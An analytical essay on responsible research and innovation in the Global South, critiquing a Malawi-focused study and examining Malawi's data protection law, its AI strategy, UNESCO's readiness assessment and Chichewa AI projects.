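India provides an example of formal public deliberation in the Global South from before the Commission drew up its keys. *Responsible innovation goes south* (Pandey, 2024) describes public consultations that the Indian government held on Bt brinjal, a genetically modified aubergine. More than 8,000 people attended events in seven states, after decades of campaigning for a public say in science. In 2010 the government indefinitely halted the crop's commercial release.

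An assessor using the six keys would easily recognise the Indian consultations as public engagement, and could record BASEflow's training under science education and its work on accountability under governance. *National Innovation System (NIS) as a Means for Development* uses all six keys, together with the four dimensions, to examine Ethiopia's science policies and regulations.

So the way funders use the headings probably hides this kind of work more than the headings themselves do. European assessors seldom evaluate small organisations in Malawi. When they do, the keys cover whether people took part but not who set the agenda, which is what the authors most want to know.

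### Communal values and irresponsible innovation

The article gives neither interview evidence nor a citation for its claim about individualist and communal values. The contrast is also risky, because people with strong community ties can still have different interests. In the cookstove project, half the Kenyan interviewees said that cooking was work only for women and girls, so a village leader's opinion of a new stove could differ from that of its users. Consent matters in Africa too. Participants at the Kampala workshop wanted research on how to obtain it for gene drive trials, with particular attention to gender.

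Pandey raises a related concern about looking for regional differences. Invited to write a chapter on responsible innovation in India, Pandey proposed writing about the debates over biotechnology. An editor suggested low-cost "frugal innovation" instead, because a Western scholar was already covering biotechnology in Europe. Pandey argues that treating frugal innovation as India's version of RRI keeps the European version as the original. The same could happen with livelihood-oriented RRI if Europeans come to expect wells and seed banks from Africa and reserve debates about advanced technology for themselves.

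Pandey also objects when officials use development needs to postpone ethical questions. Wakunuma and colleagues write that Malawi has been less interested in the social and ethical side of RRI than in survival, which comes close to that reasoning and to the "luxury argument" that Vasen rejected.

The authors' statement that, seen from the Global South, RRI's normative content "should not be prescribed" raises a more basic difficulty. Suppose a village committee runs a well using local knowledge and its own money but refuses water to families who arrived recently. The committee's work is informal, bottom-up and livelihood-oriented. To call it irresponsible, we need a standard that does not depend on the committee's approval.

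The authors do apply such standards when they criticise exploitative relationships and object that large Brazilian energy and biotechnology projects involved citizens too little. It would be more consistent to say that everyone affected by an innovation should have a fair say in it and that each country can decide how to arrange that. *Amazonian Nanobioeconomy 5.0*, a review of innovation in the Amazon, takes roughly this position. It keeps the four dimensions as guiding principles but describes responsibility as something that laboratories, indigenous communities and regulators continually negotiate.

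Other critics of European RRI want firmer moral judgements. Pansera (2025), in *What's left of responsible innovation after Gaza?*, rejects the idea that technology is neutral and argues that the field risks complicity in colonial violence if it ignores the links between advanced technology and dispossession. That case would be hard to make while leaving RRI's moral content open.

### The authors' replies and later work

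Wakunuma and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They describe the study as exploratory and its contrasts as "tentative", and say they aimed to develop a model for later research rather than to describe each country in detail. They also say the three countries do not represent all developing, emerging and developed economies, and stress how much the Global South varies.

This is a fair answer to complaints about the number of interviews. Five interviewees in Malawi are enough to suggest an idea, though they cannot represent their country, let alone Africa. But the authors are less cautious when they write that the cases make the "naivete" of worldwide keys apparent, because three examples chosen for their differences cannot establish that.

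They also reply that North and South should learn from each other. The Global South could benefit from Europe's democratic principles and ethical standards, and Europe from the way communities in the South help to produce knowledge. For example, a Dutch university could adopt something like the Brazilian university scheme without first agreeing on a definition of RRI.

The article has 37 citations in the Scopus database. Amoamo and Ruckstuhl (2024), in *Conceptualizing RRI from a Global South perspective through Indigenous innovation practices*, share its concern that a "North-Centric" approach has hidden other ways of connecting science with society. They study advanced research in New Zealand and find that Vision Mātauranga, a national policy that promotes the use of Māori knowledge, drives RRI in practice. New Zealand therefore combines indigenous knowledge with government direction and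 advanced technology, although the continuum puts indigenous knowledge at the opposite end from the other two.

The more recent *Contrasting directionalities in responsible innovation, lessons from the salmon farming industry* (2025) draws a different line between North and South by comparing Norway and Chile. Companies in Norway reject genetically modified soy as fish feed, whereas companies in Chile want it. The study attributes this to Norway's preference for caution when evidence is limited and Chile's greater readiness to try new technology, which Chile shares with the United States. A scale from capital to livelihood would not capture this disagreement, because salmon farms in both countries are commercial.

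## Artificial intelligence and institutional capacity in least developed countries

Communities can do little to govern AI by themselves. In *Socio-Ethical Implications of Using AI in Accelerating SDG3 in Least Developed Countries*, published a year before the three-country comparison, Wakunuma, Jiya and Aliyu (2020) considered how AI might speed up progress on health in LDCs and what ethical and social problems it might bring. This account is based on the article's abstract.

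### How the article arrived at health

The authors took the LDCs from a list of countries eligible for official aid, kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They used the SDG Selector, a tool from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, to identify the development goal that these countries prioritise. Among 32 African LDCs, the most common was SDG3, good health and well-being, which the authors took to suggest that health is a priority for these countries. They then used a SWOT analysis (strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats) to highlight the social and ethical implications of using AI for this goal.

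A consultancy's tool probably cannot show what a country values. The abstract does not explain how the selector ranks the goals. If it ranks them by how far a country is from reaching each one, a country where many women die in childbirth would have health at the top, even if its government spent most on roads and its citizens wanted jobs first. The ranking would be a useful measure of need, but not of what anyone there had chosen. "Most common" is also a weak result with 17 goals, because health could come first with far fewer than half of the 32 countries.

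The method also fits poorly with the authors' other work. In 2019 Wakunuma and Jiya wanted researchers to start with local ideas of responsibility, but the abstract of the 2020 article mentions no interviews or consultation in any of the 32 countries. The method is also to start with the technology and then look for a goal to apply it to, whereas livelihood-oriented RRI is supposed to start with a local need.

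In the article's defence, interviewing people in 32 countries would have been a huge undertaking, and few would dispute that health is an urgent problem in most of them. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Doha Programme of Action for the Least Developed Countries* (2026) reports that aid for medical research and basic health in African LDCs averaged only $7.26 per person in 2023, and that donors have since cut health aid severely. But national development plans or opinion surveys would have been better evidence of priorities, and the authors could have consulted them from Leicester.

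Jiya's two papers with Stahl's team on AI and the SDGs appear to be more general. Their titles, as listed in Lancashire Online Knowledge, don't refer specifically to poorer countries, and the goals apply to rich countries too.

### Why capacity matters

Institutional capacity is the money, trained staff, laws and working public bodies that a country needs to carry out a policy. European RRI relies on much of this already being in place. A European funder can attach ethical conditions to a grant and pay reviewers to check that they are met, and a regulator can step in if the project breaks the law.

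Governments that fund little research have few grants to which they can attach conditions. The UN Economic Commission for Africa puts spending on research and development in African LDCs at about 0.28 per cent of GDP, compared with a world average of 2.67 per cent. Consulting the public is also harder because only 44.6 per cent of people in these countries had electricity in 2023, up from 30.5 per cent in 2015. In the Central African Republic, a basic two-gigabyte package of mobile data costs 26.7 per cent of average national income per person, so an online consultation there would miss most of the population.

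If a chatbot advises pregnant women in a rural district, someone has to check its advice against local medical guidelines and decide whether the developer can keep the women's messages. Someone also has to be able to switch it off if it starts giving dangerous answers. This requires doctors with time to spare, officials who understand the software, and a law that applies to a developer in another country. A village may be very good at managing its well together and still be unable to do any of this. The informal, bottom-up practice that the 2021 article found in Malawi therefore cannot replace public institutions in overseeing AI.

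In his 2020 essay *The Missing Ingredient*, Patrick Backhouse argues that responsible innovation will not work in the Global South without capacity building. He was then an undergraduate at the University of Exeter, on a course led by Katie Ledingham, who was later the first author of the gene drive study. He describes three obstacles. Powerful people decide which technologies to pursue and treat public discussion as a formality. Bad roads and communications make it expensive to meet poor people. Private companies, which develop most technologies, pursue profit.

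Training more scientists would not remove these obstacles. Backhouse notes that when the African Union's development partnership recommended investing in gene drive mosquitoes, its plans for building capacity focused on scientific research, which helps a country pursue a technology it has already chosen. To question that choice, a country also needs independent social scientists and "innovation brokers", such as NGOs that bring marginalised groups into discussions with companies and officials. Backhouse asks who would fund the brokers and whose interests they would then serve.

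This is a student's essay based on published work, and it contains no new evidence that brokers succeed. But its distinction between the capacity to build a technology and the capacity to question it is useful in Malawi, where outside organisations are paying to develop some of both kinds of capacity.

### Malawi's data protection law

The 2021 article described a "policy vacuum" on RRI in the Global South. Malawi has since begun to fill it for digital technology. Its Data Protection Act of 2024 restricts what organisations can do with personal data and gives people the right to see and correct data about themselves. The Act does not mention AI, but *Malawi* (2026), a guide to AI in the criminal courts from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, says the Act should apply to AI systems that process personal data.

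Kainja (2025), in *Surveillance, privacy, and civil society*, finds that enforcement is weak. The data protection authority, set up in 2025, lacks the capacity to monitor compliance properly, and broad national security exemptions let state agencies avoid some of the rules.

The choice of authority is also awkward. The Act gave the job to the Malawi Communications Regulatory Authority (MACRA), the telecoms regulator. In 2011 Alick Kimu, a mobile phone subscriber, sued MACRA for buying a system that could intercept calls and monitor internet use. According to Kainja, the High Court ruled for Kimu because of the potential for abuse. More recently, ITWeb's *Malawi explores AI, digital IDs collaboration* reports that talks between MACRA and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) covered responsible AI, stronger data protection and using the national identity system to verify SIM cards.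 Kainja regards compulsory SIM registration and the digital identity scheme as surveillance risks because they collect so much personal data in one place.

Civil society could make up for some of a weak regulator's failings, but Kainja's seven interviewees, all familiar with digital rights in Malawi, gave several reasons why it seldom does. Many organisations see the subject as technical, and smaller ones fear a backlash if they challenge the government. One interviewee said the pressure to meet immediate needs makes digital rights look like a "luxury issue", much like the "luxury argument" that Vasen criticised. Donors have traditionally funded work on health, education, democracy and livelihoods. If health is the priority, as the 2020 article concluded, there may be plenty of support for a health app but very little for a group that wants to know how the app uses patients' data.

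Kainja did the interviews in August 2025, when the authority was very new, and it has been more active since. In July 2026 it consulted on draft regulations requiring organisations that handle personal data to register. Phiri (2026), in *Proposed data fees trigger firms' panic*, reports proposed annual fees of 50,000 to about 7 million kwacha and a planned starting date of 1 September. Firms objected to the cost. allAfrica's *Malawi* (2026) describes those at the consultation, in a Lilongwe hotel, as representatives of the private sector and "other key institutions". MACRA's head of data protection, Daniel Chiwoni, told Chiputula (2026), in *MACRA targets stronger data protection compliance*, that "everyone has got a say" before the authority settles the fees. Companies would have had more reason to attend a meeting about fees than the people whose data they hold, though those people have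 more at stake in the enforcement that registration is meant to improve.

MACRA has also begun to use the Act in public. allAfrica's *Malawi* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the authority warned that people who share intimate videos without consent could face prison and fines of up to 20 million kwacha. A month later, Chiwoni told Nation Online's *Malawians embrace digital rights, urge accountability* (2026) that complaints to the authority were increasing and that this reflected greater public understanding of data protection, though it could equally reflect more abuse. Either way, more Malawians now know where to complain, but the number of complaints that end in a remedy would be a better measure of enforcement, especially for complaints about government bodies.

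### The AI strategy and the planned bill

Malawi had no general law on AI in March 2026, according to the Blavatnik School of Government, but prosecutors and defence lawyers already use ChatGPT and AI-powered legal search engines. A few judges use commercial tools to summarise case files and proofread draft judgments. Malawi's director of public prosecutions has called for rules, warning that AI could "create chaos in courtrooms". The EU pays for judges' training in the responsible use of AI. The February 2026 session covered how AI works and affects judicial processes, but did not specifically discuss how to detect deepfakes.

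Malawi's government is working on a national AI strategy. The Department of E-Government is leading the work, with UNDP and a public body, the Public Private Partnership Commission, as partners, according to ITWeb's *Malawi initiates dialogue on AI strategy*. They have held workshops in the regions, though ITWeb does not name the groups that took part. UNDP had recommended a strategy. Its *Digital Readiness Assessment (DRA) Malawi Report* (2026) reports wider digital identity coverage and growing mobile connectivity, but also continuing problems with cost, skills and rural access.

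ITWeb's *Malawi drafts AI bill to govern public sector tech* reports that the government is finalising the strategy and will follow it with a bill to promote innovation while protecting privacy and accountability. Telecompaper's *Malawi drafts AI Bill* (2026) describes the strategy as still in draft and quotes the information minister, Shadric Namalomba, as wanting the bill in parliament before December. It is now December, and there is no apparent news of the bill. A delay of a few months would not matter much, since writing the bill before the strategy is ready might make it worse.

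Passing a law may also be easier than applying it. Prosper Mopiwa, the senior official at the Department of E-Government, complained of fragmented computer systems, weak regulation and ministries that use private email for official business. Zodiak Online's *Over 9,000 Govt Sites Unconnected as Malawi Pushes Digital and AI Transformation* reports a plan to connect more than 500 public institutions and 2,000 schools, which would leave most of the more than 9,000 unconnected sites offline. The Nyasa Times opinion article *Malawi Needs a Real Digital and AI Strategy, Not Just Online Forms* (2026) calls the president's digital plans piecemeal.

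### UNESCO's readiness assessment

A third UN body, UNESCO, has been assessing whether Malawi is ready for AI. Its Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a country's laws, institutions, infrastructure and skills, and the resulting report is meant to guide the national strategy. Malawi's education ministry ran the exercise with UNESCO's support. NCST (2026), the country's science and technology commission, gives 22 July 2026 as the date of the workshop to validate the report, and lists government bodies, academics, companies, civil society organisations, technical experts and development partners among those who supplied information.

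In June 2025, a minister announced that Malawi was among 28 African countries that had completed the assessment, according to allAfrica's *Malawi* (2025). But thirteen months later, participants at the workshop were still discussing what NCST calls preliminary findings. Work on the strategy had already begun by then, so the assessment probably influenced it less than UNESCO intended.

ITWeb's *Malawi moves to strengthen AI ecosystem* reports that 27.7 per cent of Malawi's population is online and 4.2 per cent of households own a computer. The report calls for stronger data protection, investment in local energy and affordable data, and AI systems designed for local conditions to reduce class, youth and gender biases.

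UNESCO uses the same methodology in many countries, and Uganda held its own validation workshop in May 2026 (Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, *Government of Uganda and UNESCO Validate Uganda’s AI Readiness Report*, 2026). The objection that Wakunuma and Jiya raised against the EU keys seems weaker here, because Malawi and Uganda are members of UNESCO and have a voice in its standards, which they do not have in the European Commission's. UNESCO also assesses what a country has and lacks before recommending anything. Using the same questions in every country does much less harm to local priorities than prescribing the same answers, as long as the people consulted can add questions of their own.

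### AI in Chichewa

About 70 per cent of Malawians speak Chichewa, but AI models have had little Chichewa text to learn from. ITWeb's *Malawi develops Chichewa AI models* describes a project to collect licensed material from government archives and the media and use it to build systems that people can talk or write to. The planned uses include chatbots for small farmers, better access to financial services, and "task-shifting" in health care, which usually means giving work to staff with less specialised training. Task-shifting is close to the subject of the 2020 article.

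The project would make AI accessible to people excluded by language, including many who cannot read. Its use of local languages does not mean that it is locally controlled. According to Nation Online's *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project* (2026), the World Bank selected Malawi for the pilot and the Gates Foundation is paying for it. The government held a workshop in Lilongwe on the "data trust", the body that will hold the language material, but ITWeb does not report whether farmers or patients helped choose the uses.

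Their involvement would improve the technology as well as its legitimacy. Official documents and news reports are written in a formal style, and a farmer describing a sick goat may speak quite differently. Farmers could test whether the chatbot understands them and gives advice they can afford to follow. They should also have a say in whether the trust can license their recorded speech to companies abroad. These are questions of inclusion and responsiveness, two of the four dimensions, and the Data Protection Act gives Malawi a legal basis for addressing at least some of them.

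### Importing proven AI

The UN Technology Bank, which helps LDCs acquire and use technology, recommends a faster route in a policy brief on AI. *A Call to Turn Artificial Intelligence into a Development Asset*, Maharaj's introduction to the brief, identifies persistent gaps in governance, infrastructure and skills across the 44 LDCs and calls for work on all three at once. Maharaj also wants these countries to bring in and adapt AI applications that have already proved useful in health, farming and public administration.

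This makes sense for countries that cannot afford to develop everything themselves. However, they risk adopting applications long before they can govern them, since a ministry can install software in weeks but may need years to train a regulator's staff. The approach would also leave LDCs as recipients of finished products, as Vasen feared.

How well imported AI works in least developed countries depends largely on how far they can adapt it. A tool for deciding which patients a nurse should see first, for example, may have been trained on data from hospitals with laboratories and reliable electricity. A Malawian clinic would need permission to inspect and change it, staff who could test it on local patients, and the right to reject it if it failed. The UN Technology Bank (2026) has worked with Malawi to assess the country's technology needs. It planned a launch event for May 2026 and intends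 to follow the assessment with low-cost projects. Donors could write the clinic's three requirements into the contracts for such projects and pay for the testing.
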